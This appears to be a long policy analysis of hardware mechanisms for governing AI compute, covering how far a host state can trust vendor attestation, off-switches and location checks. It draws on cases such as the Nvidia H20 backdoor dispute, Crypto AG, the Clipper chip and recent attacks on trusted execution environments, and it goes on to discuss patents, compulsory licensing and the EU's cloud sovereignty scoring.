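CNAS, the Washington think tank behind the index of sovereign AI projects, argues that confidential computing can protect host states that use US technology. The argument is strong where the danger is foreign access to data. If US investigators ordered the operator to hand over the hospital's patient records, the operator's engineers could supply only encrypted data, even while the accelerators were processing the records. Encrypting the records only in storage would leave them exposed during processing.

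Confidential computing does not protect the service from a shutdown. The operator could still cancel the hospital's job, and the vendor could still withhold updates. When Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026, customers lost access to them, and keeping customer data secret would not have restored that access.

A protected area on a chip can also hide work from the host state. A foreign customer could train a banned model there, and neither the operator nor the state's inspectors could read the data. The state could require customers to attest to certain facts about their work, but the technology for proving such facts about large training runs still requires R&D. Until it is ready, the state may have to choose between protecting a customer such as a hospital from foreign investigators and being able to inspect what other customers do.

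The protection also depends on the vendor's root of trust, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on other chips. Even if the protection has no flaw, the hospital must trust the vendor not to certify a false environment or sign firmware that leaks its data. Confidential computing therefore reduces the hospital's dependence on the operator more than on the vendor.

### Sharing keys among governments

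Several proposals would require more than one government to sign a chip's licence. Each government would hold its own signing key, and the chip would accept a licence only with enough valid signatures. Petrie recommends this mainly because a thief would then have to steal several keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes proposals in which a licence would need approval from all or a majority of a group of governments.

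If n governments each hold one key and a licence needs k signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. If five governments, including the host state, each hold one key for the hypothetical site's licences, 6 − k refusals are enough.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that would halt the site | Can the host state keep it running alone? | Can the host state halt it by refusing to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
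| 1 of 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | No | Yes |

The host state hardly needs a veto, because it can already cut the power. It cannot keep the machines running when other governments object, and only the first arrangement would let it do so. The other governments would have little reason to accept that arrangement, since the host state could renew every licence itself and they could never stop the site. A majority rule is a plausible compromise, but it protects the host state only if the other governments act independently. If three of them are close allies, they can together halt the site or approve work that the host state opposes.

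Nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several parties approve training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists unresolved questions about who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one of them does not answer. The last question is especially important for the hospital, because a slow reply from a government could stop its service as effectively as a refusal.

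Sharing the licence key is also not enough if the vendor alone can sign new firmware, since an update might replace the list of signatories. FlexHEG avoids this by requiring the signatories to approve updates too. But if a majority of them can change the rules for later approvals, they could vote to remove the host state. To prevent this, the host state would need a rule, fixed in the hardware, that nobody can remove its key without its consent.

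## Can a state rely on a mechanism it cannot inspect?

A rule fixed in hardware protects the host state's key only if the chip really follows the rule. The state usually has to take this on trust, because vendors keep the designs of advanced accelerators secret. The argument against relying on such chips has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measurement that a chip reports is only as good as the chip's root of trust.
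2. The vendor holds the design of that root and the keys that certify it.
3. A state that relies on the measurement is therefore measuring the vendor's word.

### How much depends on the vendor's word?

If all 30,000 accelerators at the invented 50-megawatt site sent signed reports that they were idle while the utility's meter showed 45 megawatts, officials would know that something was wrong without knowing anything about the chips. The first premise therefore matters most for facts that no outside instrument can check. If 800 accelerators reported that they were serving the hospital while they were training a model, the main meter would probably show nothing unusual.

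A location check is a mixed case. The speed of light limits how far away the responding device can be, but officials have only the vendor's word that no other device holds a copy of the chip's key.

A hidden function in the wrong part of a chip could falsify almost everything the chip reports. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of a small processor inside Nvidia's accelerators that "has full access to everything in the GPU". They add that its security logic appears to be formally verified, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that it meets a specification. Formal verification protects well against accidental errors, but outsiders still have to trust that Nvidia chose the right specification and built what it had verified.

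The second premise is broadly true of today's accelerators, but it omits some of the companies involved. TSMC manufactures the chips, and other firms supply server components with their own firmware, so the state may be relying on assurances from several companies. The premise could also stop being true. Amazon replaces the network cards in some of its Nvidia servers with its own, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a similar replacement could hold a guarantee processor that Nvidia did not design.

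*Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), an article on security in AI accelerators, is more favourable, arguing that attestation lets organisations replace assumptions about software with "verifiable hardware-level proof". This is fair as far as the operator is concerned, because if the chip works as designed, the operator cannot run altered firmware and still produce a valid report. But a valid report does not rule out tampering by the vendor, because it is authenticated with the vendor's own certificate.

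Whether a state can rely on the vendor's reports therefore depends on whom it distrusts. If the control specification only requires the mechanism to withstand a lying operator, a report that depends on the vendor is useful independent evidence. If the specification also covers a lying vendor or the vendor's home government, the report is no longer independent, because it depends on a party the state is trying to check. Collecting more reports does not help in that case, because all 30,000 could be false for the same reason.

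### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China's dispute with Nvidia began when the Chinese government refused to take the company's word about its H20 chip. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China. The US government approved its sale there in July 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and submit supporting materials.

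Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". The statement did not describe any test that had found either function in an H20.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). A commentary in the state-run People's Daily then demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. On 5 August, Nvidia published a longer denial in English and Chinese (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would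 be a permanent flaw that would help hackers, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

Nvidia could not disprove this with a demonstration, because nobody can try every possible command. It could hand over design documents, but the regulator would have to trust that they matched the chips. Full disclosure would also expose trade secrets in a country where Huawei makes competing accelerators. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* cites the AI expert Guo Tao, who called this a dilemma of "proving innocence". Wang Peng, a researcher in Beijing, said that Nvidia's statement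 lacked technical evidence and that building trust would require technical audits, code reviews or third-party checks.

China had the easier task, since it could have proved the accusation by shutting down one H20 remotely in front of independent engineers. It published no such demonstration, which counts somewhat against the accusation, but not decisively. A hidden function can be very hard to find, and a government that found one might keep its methods secret. Chinese officials also had a commercial reason to doubt a chip that competed with domestic ones, as Nvidia did to deny the charge.

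The regulator does not appear to have published any finding since. Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, though it can precede a formal review. China completed such a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron in about seven weeks in 2023. Micron failed the review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

China restricted Nvidia's sales without a formal review. By 12 August 2025, the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, regulators banned the largest Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including one newly designed for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of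 growing pushback from China* (2025).

After the US government allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing told customs officials not to let it in, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. By May 2026, US licences allowed each approved Chinese company to buy up to 75,000 H200s, but Beijing's hesitation had stalled every sale, Quartz (2026) reported. These decisions probably had as much to do with trade and support for Chinese chipmakers as with backdoors. But the Chinese trade scholar Tu Xinquan told China Daily that the security concerns were "not baseless".

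A truthful denial also covers only the chips that exist when the vendor issues the denial. In its August statement, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers choose to use. Its later location software was "customer-installed", according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, but by December 2026 Nvidia was making it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. This does not contradict the denial of hidden functions in the hardware, but it shows how quickly a vendor can make an optional feature a condition of supply.

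US law may not provide the missing assurance either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out interpreting the bill as *requiring* one. A vendor could still add one voluntarily or under another law.

### Crypto AG and the Clipper chip

A vendor has a strong reason to be honest, because customers would leave if they discovered a backdoor, but discovery can take decades. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They weakened the encryption in many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and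 the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

The machines appeared to work perfectly in ordinary use, because one embassy could encrypt a message and another could decrypt it. A disconnection test would not have revealed the problem either, because the agencies intercepted messages in transit and did not need a link to the machines.

Some customers became suspicious. Iran arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he did not know who owned the company. According to a CIA history obtained by the Post, Iran resumed buying the machines almost immediately. Perhaps it lacked a better supplier, or thought it could choose safe models. The Soviet Union and China never became customers.

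Nvidia is much less likely than Crypto AG to keep such a secret, because it is a large listed company with many engineers, and well-funded rivals study its products. The Crypto AG case also shows only that a vendor can hide a way to read messages, whereas anybody who used an off-switch would reveal it the first time. But that is little reassurance to a state that fears the switch being used once, in a war.

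The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, and was open about keeping a way for its own agencies to listen. Two government bodies were each to hold half of every chip's key. The chip attached a data field to each call, from which agencies with both halves could recover the key for that call. But the encryption method itself was secret.

In 1993, five outside cryptographers studied the secret method at the government's invitation and found no significant weakness. The government published the method in 1998, and nobody has since published a practical way to break the full version.

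In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found the fault in another part of the design by testing a prototype device, without knowing the secret method. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to validate the field that let the agencies recover a call's key. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a user needed about 42 minutes on average to find a false field that passed the check. The call would then stay encrypted, but the agencies could not recover its key.

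Blaze showed that users could shut the government out, but later accounts often describe the flaw differently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a US policy group, writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, and Nvidia's statement mentions malicious tampering. The failure Blaze found is more relevant to a host state, because it means that a control mechanism can look intact to the authority relying on it and still not work. The Center adds that only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

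Blaze's success also slightly weakens the argument against closed mechanisms, because it shows that an outsider with a working device and enough freedom to experiment can find some faults without seeing the design. But Blaze was looking for weaknesses in a function that everyone knew existed, whereas Crypto AG's customers did not know what to look for.

### When the protection itself breaks

An honest vendor can also be wrong about how secure its chip is. Between September 2025 and January 2026, several research teams broke the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks were Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven; WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University; RMPocalypse, from ETH Zurich; and StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA.

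| Attack | Whose protection it broke | Access needed | Equipment | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel, AMD | Physical access to the server | About $50 | Outside what the product protects against |
| WireTap | Intel | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Outside what the product protects against |
| TEE.fail | Intel, AMD | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Outside what the product protects against |
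| RMPocalypse | AMD | Control of the host's software | None | AMD issued fixes |
| StackWarp | AMD | Control of the host's software | None | AMD issued fixes |

TEE.fail is the most worrying of these for a regulator. The attack worked on servers with current memory and extracted secret keys that the processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports that look genuine. Nvidia's protected mode relies partly on the server's main processor, and TEE.fail showed that the stolen keys could make unprotected AI work appear protected. Nvidia replied that physical security reduces the risk.

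The vendors' position is consistent. Petrie and Aarne had already noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering. This position is also reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building and wants to reassure its customers. But at the invented site, the operator the state wants to check controls the building, and its technicians can open any of the 3,750 servers, so the state would be relying on the chip in circumstances that the vendors exclude.

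An imperfect chip can be adequate if cheating leaves traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard of tamper evidence, which is comparable to nuclear inspections. Seals and cameras might not stop a technician from opening one server, but opening hundreds unnoticed would be difficult. However, opening one server may be enough to cheat if a key stolen from it can sign reports on behalf of others. Inspectors would therefore have to check that each report came from the expected machine, and the vendor would have to cancel stolen keys quickly.

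### Secret reviews and open designs

A state could ask to read the vendor's code under a confidentiality agreement. Britain tried this with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the equipment Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and staffed it with people who had British security clearance. The board overseeing the centre reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. The reviewers had found serious defects, and they could not generally confirm that the networks were running the code they had read.

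The reviewers had difficulty because Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program did not reliably produce the same result each time. If a vendor fixes this, officials at the invented site can build the firmware themselves from the reviewed code and compare its hash with that of the vendor's signed version. They would have to repeat the comparison after every update. The review would not cover the circuits that run the firmware, and the Clipper panel's experience suggests that it should cover the whole system, not just the part that looks most important.

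Anyone can review an open root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions two designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend for the guarantee processor in flexHEG. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, is a design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, is a block that goes inside larger data-centre chips. Both projects publish their circuit designs and firmware, so an outsider can look for mistakes without having to wait for a prototype, as Blaze did.

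If only the vendor can sign firmware for a root of trust, it can still load a version designed not to work in the host state, even when the root's design is published. An open root of trust also does not ensure that the rest of the accelerator works as claimed. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is meant to avoid this latter problem by checking the accelerator's data directly.

### Does the finished chip match the design?

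A published chip design is mostly text that describes how circuits should behave. Software converts this text into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates into a layout, and a factory prints the layout onto silicon in dozens of layers. Someone could add or change a few circuits at any of these steps, and the chip could still pass every published test. Even open-source projects often cannot publish the final layout, because it contains the factory's confidential components.

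Nobody can check a chip by calculating its hash, as officials can with a copy of a program. Officials could query the chip for its identity, but whoever altered it could also make it return the expected response. The alteration might be tiny, since one of Petrie's proposed security blocks would need only about one two-millionth of the transistors on an Nvidia H100.

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Puschner and colleagues tested this approach in Germany in 2023. They ground down four chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files to which they had made 40 changes. They found 37, and the three they missed were all in the chip from the 28-nanometre generation, which had the smallest features. They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits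 that make up a chip.

These results are impressive, but current accelerators have much smaller features than the chips tested. At the same false-alarm rate, 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 alarms for specialists to investigate. Becker and colleagues also showed in 2013 that somebody could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, without altering its visible shapes or wires. Later researchers found that electron microscopes can detect some of these changes, though this takes extra work.

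Imaging destroys the chip, so officials can check only a sample. If somebody had altered 10 percent of the 30,000 accelerators, imaging 29 random ones would give a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. If only 1 percent were altered, officials would have to destroy about 300 for the same chance. A much smaller sample might be enough in practice, because a factory prints all chips in a batch from the same masks, so a change to the masks affects the whole batch. The officials must choose the sample themselves from the accelerators delivered to the site, since a vendor could otherwise supply unaltered ones.

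Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to depend less on imaging. The state could put the sensitive logic on an FPGA, a chip that its owner configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes it easier to inspect, and a factory would struggle to plant a useful backdoor without knowing what each part of the chip would do. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and decide by majority vote. One compromised processor could not then change the result, but two could if their manufacturers answered to the same government. Petrie and Aarne warn that a compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

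### The vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors have good reasons to keep at least part of a design closed. Most obviously, a competitor could copy circuits that cost billions of dollars to develop. A government that reviews a design in secret might also pass it to domestic companies, or keep the flaws it finds secret and use them against the vendor's other customers. The host state's rivals could also demand the same review.

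There is also a security argument for keeping a mechanism secret. In cryptography, designers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the key, which they can replace if it leaks. Hardware is harder to defend, because an attacker with a microscope can study a chip for months and the owner cannot replace its circuits. Petrie and Aarne write that makers of secure hardware therefore commonly rely on keeping their designs secret. In April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and the company Private Machines, held the highest US rating for physical protection, and neither company published much about how its protection worked. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although an older IBM device had been broken.

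Secrecy of this kind delays an attacker, but it doesn't help a state that worries about the vendor, and it keeps away people like Blaze who might report a fault. Nvidia calls for "independent validation" in its statement, so the disagreement is partly about who should do this and how much they may see. In the H20 dispute, neither government would have been a neutral reviewer.

Vendors could keep the accelerator closed and open only the part that the state has to trust. Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor can be small and simple, and that its maker could publish the design without revealing trade secrets, because the processor has little to do with the accelerator's speed. It would also be cheaper to image than a whole accelerator. The host state could require such a processor in the next purchase. For the 30,000 accelerators it already has, it would need either a version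 that technicians can retrofit or evidence from meters and inspectors that doesn't come from the chips.

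## What changes when a mechanism is patented?

A company that patents a mechanism has to publish how it works, so officials in the host state can read the design of a patented off-switch or location check. But where the patent applies, nobody may make, use, sell or import the mechanism without the owner's permission. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement, sets the main international rules and requires members to let patents last at least 20 years from filing.

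| Mechanism | Can officials read the design? | May another company build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only if the vendor agrees | Yes, if it works out the design honestly |
| Patented | Yes | Only with the owner's permission |
| Patented, with secret firmware and keys | In outline | Only with permission, and it must write its own firmware |
| Published under an open licence | Yes | Yes, on the licence's terms |

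### What a patent shows

A patent examiner compares an application with earlier publications and decides whether the invention is new, inventive and capable of industrial use. The TRIPS agreement also requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. The examiner works from documents and normally does not test the invention. A patent on an off-switch therefore does not show that anyone has built one, that it would stop a chip, or that an attacker could not bypass it.

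An application shows even less, because the examiner may still reject it. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, often before they reach a decision. Governments can also keep sensitive inventions secret. *AI and Intellectual Property*, by the barristers' chambers 3PB, lists patent secrecy directions among the UK's controls on technology with military uses.

Technical studies may leave out patents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. A regulator who relied on such a study alone could pick a workable mechanism that one company has the right to withhold.

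### When the law requires a patented mechanism

Suppose the host state must choose between a patented location check and an unpatented one that costs $20 more per accelerator. Before the decision, the patent's owner can charge at most $20 per accelerator, or $600,000 for the 30,000 accelerators at the invented site. The state then makes the patented check compulsory, and the operator installs it. If switching to the other check would now cost another $500 per accelerator, the owner can charge up to $520 each, or $15.6 million. Economists call this hold-up. The owner could also refuse to license the check.

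Something similar happened to the maker of the BlackBerry, which paid $612.5 million in 2006 to settle with NTP, a company that held patents on wireless email but sold no products. NTP had asked a court to shut down the US service, and the US government had intervened because its own employees relied on their BlackBerrys. The patent office had already rejected NTP's patents, but its decisions were not yet final.

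Experts disagree about how often patent owners can extract such sums. In 2014, the lawyers Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett estimated that royalties on a $400 smartphone could exceed $120. The economists Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki later calculated that phone makers paid about 3.4 percent of the price, or less than $14 on a $400 phone. But many owners of phone patents also make phones and need licences from each other, which restrains their demands. The owner of a single compulsory chip mechanism might need no licences in return, and so might not face this restraint. Even a 3.4 percent royalty would exceed the added cost of 1 to 2 percent that might be acceptable for control mechanisms in typical cases.

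A state can reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a particular design. For example, a rule could require a check showing that every accelerator is within 1,500 kilometres of a landmark server, and companies could choose how to comply. If only one design will do, the state should agree the price before it makes the design compulsory.

### How patents affected cryptography

The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr published a fast, simple method for digital signatures in 1989 and patented it. In 1991, the US standards agency NIST proposed a different method, DSA, which it wanted to be royalty-free. Schnorr maintained that DSA infringed his patent, but NIST disagreed and made DSA a federal standard in 1994. A later version, ECDSA, became widely used.

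Schnorr's method had technical advantages, including a 1996 proof that it was secure under idealised assumptions. Cryptographers had no comparable proof for DSA. Bitcoin still started with ECDSA in 2009 and added Schnorr signatures in 2021, more than a decade after the patent expired. The patent was probably not the only cause of the delay, since developers also tend to choose methods that existing software supports.

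Chip mechanisms could split in the same way. If one group of countries adopts a patented location check and another designs around it, inspectors at the invented site may need equipment for both. Companies might also avoid the better check for 20 years.

In 2003, the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid the Canadian company Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents on elliptic-curve cryptography, the mathematics behind ECDSA. The NSA could extend its rights to companies that built equipment for protecting national-security information, so those companies did not have to negotiate with Certicom themselves.

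That licence left ordinary commercial products open to patent claims, and Certicom sued Sony in 2007 over copy-protection technology. In 2011, engineers from Cisco and the NSA published a description of elliptic-curve methods based on sources from 1994 and earlier, which helped companies avoid newer, patented techniques. A host state that buys a licence like the NSA's should therefore check that it covers commercial data centres as well as government equipment.

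### Where the patent applies

A patent applies only in the country or region that grants it. If the owner of an off-switch never filed for a patent in the host state, local companies may copy the published design there without paying. This helps little if the chips are made in a country where the owner does have a patent. With a patent in Taiwan, the owner could ask a court there to stop TSMC from making accelerators with the switch, even if all of them were for the host state.

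Systems that cross a border are harder to classify. Part of the BlackBerry system was in Canada. A US appeals court ruled in 2005 that customers could still infringe NTP's patents on the system as a whole by using it in the United States, but not its patents on methods if one step took place in Canada. A location check that uses a landmark server in a neighbouring country could raise the same question.

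Even where a patent applies, its owner needs a court to enforce it. At the hypothetical site, this would be a court in the host state, applying a law that the host's parliament can change. A vendor can withhold a signed update without going to court, but a patent owner cannot switch off a location check merely by refusing a licence. A patent therefore usually limits the state's remaining control less than a key held abroad does. It mainly affects what the state can buy or build next.

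### Legal ways around a patent

Many standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise generally covers only the patent claims that a company must infringe to follow the standard. Companies can also disagree about what is fair. Microsoft said that Motorola's demands for patents on video and Wi-Fi standards would cost it about $4 billion a year. In 2013, a US judge set the fair amount at about $1.8 million.

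A government can also issue a compulsory licence, which lets somebody use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Under Article 31 of TRIPS, the applicant must normally first try to get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms. The government may waive this requirement in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. It must pay or require adequate compensation and allow an independent review.

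Article 31 is stricter for chips, allowing governments to issue compulsory licences for semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive behaviour. The host state could probably authorise a patented device for its own inspectors. A licence for the foreign operator's commercial accelerators would be harder to justify, unless a court or regulator had found that the patent's owner was abusing its position. A lawyer might argue that a location check in software is not semiconductor technology.

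Production under a compulsory licence must also mainly supply the domestic market. A state without a chip factory therefore could not rely on another country to license production just for export to it. WTO members created an exception for this situation, but only for pharmaceutical products.

Article 73 of TRIPS lets a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests during a war or "other emergency in international relations". During the COVID-19 pandemic, some scholars suggested using the article to suspend patents on medicines and vaccines (Oke, *COVID-19, Pandemics, and the National Security Exception in the TRIPS Agreement*). The United States argued to a WTO panel in 2019 that each country decides for itself when its security interests require such action (*U.S. Third Party Submission*).

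Qatar had complained to the panel that Saudi Arabia failed to protect the intellectual property of the Qatari broadcaster beIN. According to ASIL's *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*, the panel agreed in 2020 that there was an emergency. It accepted that Saudi Arabia could prevent beIN from hiring lawyers for civil cases, but not that it could decline to apply criminal penalties to the Saudi company accused of infringement. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which was no longer functioning. According to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*, Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022 without seeking adoption of the panel's report. The ruling therefore never became binding.

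The panel's reasoning would help a host state that was in a serious crisis with the patent owner's home country, if suspending the patent were plausibly connected to the host state's security. It would be very unlikely to cover an ordinary dispute over price.

At home, the US government can use an invention covered by a US patent without the owner's permission, or authorise a contractor to do so on its behalf, under 28 U.S.C. 1498. The owner can sue the government for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The law does not cover claims that arise in a foreign country, so it would not help US officials at the invented site. The host state would need a similar law of its own, such as Britain's rules on "Crown use".

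All of these routes provide only permission to use the patented mechanism. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but the South African company Afrigen did not announce a laboratory-scale version until February 2022, because it had to work out much of the process itself. Advanced chips are at least as hard to manufacture as the vaccine. A compulsory licence also would not give the host state the vendor's firmware-signing key.

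### The AIEP "governance chip"

Two applicants are seeking patents on mechanisms of this kind. AIEP, a set of specifications by Neil Grassby and Phatfella Limited, includes a separate "governance chip" for AI systems. The chip would store rules for an AI, monitor the AI's "goal vector" and intervene if its goals departed from those rules. It would also issue a cryptographic certificate of compliance.

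Grassby (2026), in *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer*, argues that an AI could not tamper with the chip no matter how capable it became, because software cannot reach physically isolated hardware. Isolation makes attacks harder, but the RMPocalypse and StackWarp attacks on AMD processors showed that software can sometimes break protections built into hardware. It is also unclear how the chip would identify the goals it is meant to monitor, since researchers cannot yet reliably read them from the numbers inside an AI model.

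Grassby labels many of the claims "Demonstrated" but often cites only AIEP's own specifications. The chip does not exist yet. AIEP's web summary, *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer* (2026), describes a software emulator that shows how the protocol would work "when the silicon exists" but does not simulate the chip. No independent test appears to be public.

The legal status is also uncertain. AIEP's *Patents* lists 19 UK applications, all still pending, including one for the chip from November 2025. But AIEP's *IP & Licensing* describes the chip application as "Registered". It also reserves the full specifications for licensees and institutional partners, and allows only licensees that have completed AIEP's certification process to call themselves "AIEP Certified". If the host state required this certificate at the invented site, AIEP's owner could block compliance by refusing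 to issue it, even if the UK never granted a patent.

### Das's "execution finality" drafts

Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India, proposes to separate the computer that suggests an action from the authority that allows it to take effect. Das (2026), in *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?*, gives the example of a country that uses a foreign AI to assess claims for flood relief:

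1. The AI recommends paying a certain applicant 25,000 units of local currency. Nothing happens yet.
2. A domestic authority checks the applicant's identity, the programme's rules, the budget and any other conditions the government has chosen.
3. If the payment passes, the authority issues a permit for that exact payment, which works only once.
4. The treasury's payment gateway compares the permit with the instruction it has received. If somebody has changed 25,000 to 250,000, the gateway rejects the payment.

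This would give the host state some control over the effects of the AI's work where results enter domestic systems, without the state needing to own the accelerators. But the gateway has to cover every route to the payment system, and it cannot stop the foreign computer from reading unencrypted data. Das acknowledges that the country would still depend on the foreign provider for computing. The design would therefore not keep the hospital's service running if the operator withdrew.

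Das has published working software and reports that it passed all 741 tests, 260 of them specific to this proposal. In one kind of test, up to 32 processes tried to use the same permit at once, and only one succeeded. Approving and carrying out a simulated payment took 2.2 milliseconds on average, excluding delays from real payment systems and networks. These are the developer's own tests of a software model, and there is no hardware version. Das says that real deployments need independent benchmarks. A related draft, *Hardware-Rooted National Control to Prevent Covert Intelligence Data Export* (Das, 2026), also covers accelerators but does not yet define a complete device protocol.

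Both documents are internet drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Publication does not mean that the IETF has approved a proposal, so a company would be wrong to advertise Das's design as an "IETF standard". A draft is valid for at most six months and, according to its status notice, should be cited only as "work in progress". By contrast, the IETF (2024) describes an Internet Standard as a stable specification with several independent implementations that work together and substantial operational experience.

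In *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-child-safe-rendering-finality* (2026), submitted to the IETF, Das promises FRAND licences only for claims necessary to implement a specification the IETF has adopted. Das may license everything else on other terms, including exclusively to one company. The main application runs to about 8,598 pages, and no patent office has yet granted any of its claims, so nobody can know how much of the design any eventual patents would cover.

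Das is willing to consider free licences for governments' non-commercial work in areas such as public safety, but each would need a separate written agreement. Das cannot afford to apply for a patent in every country. Where it never obtains one, a government could use the published design without a licence from Das, though it would still have to check for other companies' patents.

### The case for patents

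Without patents, a company might keep its design secret. Officials can study a patented design before they buy it, and outside researchers can look for weaknesses. Many countries also allow experiments on a patented invention without the owner's permission. The US exception is very narrow, so a laboratory there may need permission to build a test device.

Patents also give companies a reason to invest in control mechanisms. A mechanism may take years to develop and does not make an accelerator faster, so customers have little reason to pay extra for it. If competitors could copy the result at once, few companies might be willing to pay for the research. Enforcement mechanisms are still largely proposals, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes, so a lot of development work still needs funding.

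This argument is weaker when the law requires the mechanism, because the law then creates the demand, and the owner's income may depend more on how hard it is to switch than on how good the invention is. Governments can also pay for research in other ways. CNAS (2024) recommends direct funding and easier export licensing for companies that develop secure hardware. A government that funds the work could require an open licence in return and withhold the final payment until independent engineers have tested a working device.

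## How can the results be combined into one assessment?

Tests of the five control functions produce dozens of results, but a minister briefing parliament will want one or two numbers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has used a scheme that reduces many answers about cloud services to two results. According to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), it used the scheme to help choose four providers in April 2026 for a €180 million contract to serve EU institutions.

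### How the Commission scores a bid

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives. For each one, evaluators give the bid an assurance level, called SEAL, from 0 to 4. At SEAL-0, parties outside the EU have exclusive control. Their control is indirect at SEAL-2 and marginal at SEAL-3, and SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. The evaluators also calculate a score:

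sovereignty score = sum over all objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Suppose the host state is an EU member and the foreign operator of the hypothetical 50-megawatt site bids through a local subsidiary. The table uses the Commission's weights, but its other figures are invented.

| Objective | Weight | Share of points earned | Added to score | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, financing, decision-making) | 15% | 60% | 9 | 2 |
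| Legal (exposure to foreign law) | 10% | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Operational (ability to run the service without foreign help) | 15% | 40% | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| Technology (openness, independence) | 15% | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Environment | 5% | 100% | 5 | 4 |
| **Result** | 100% | | **62** | **1** |

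The bid scores 62 out of 100, but the European Commission would reject it because its overall SEAL is below SEAL-2, the minimum the tender required. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* defines a bid's overall SEAL as its lowest SEAL in any objective. The score only ranks the bids that pass, so a provider can't make up for foreign control of its operations by buying clean electricity.

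Other governments should be careful about copying the weights. The Commission gave legal matters and security only 10 percent each partly because other rules in the tender already covered them.

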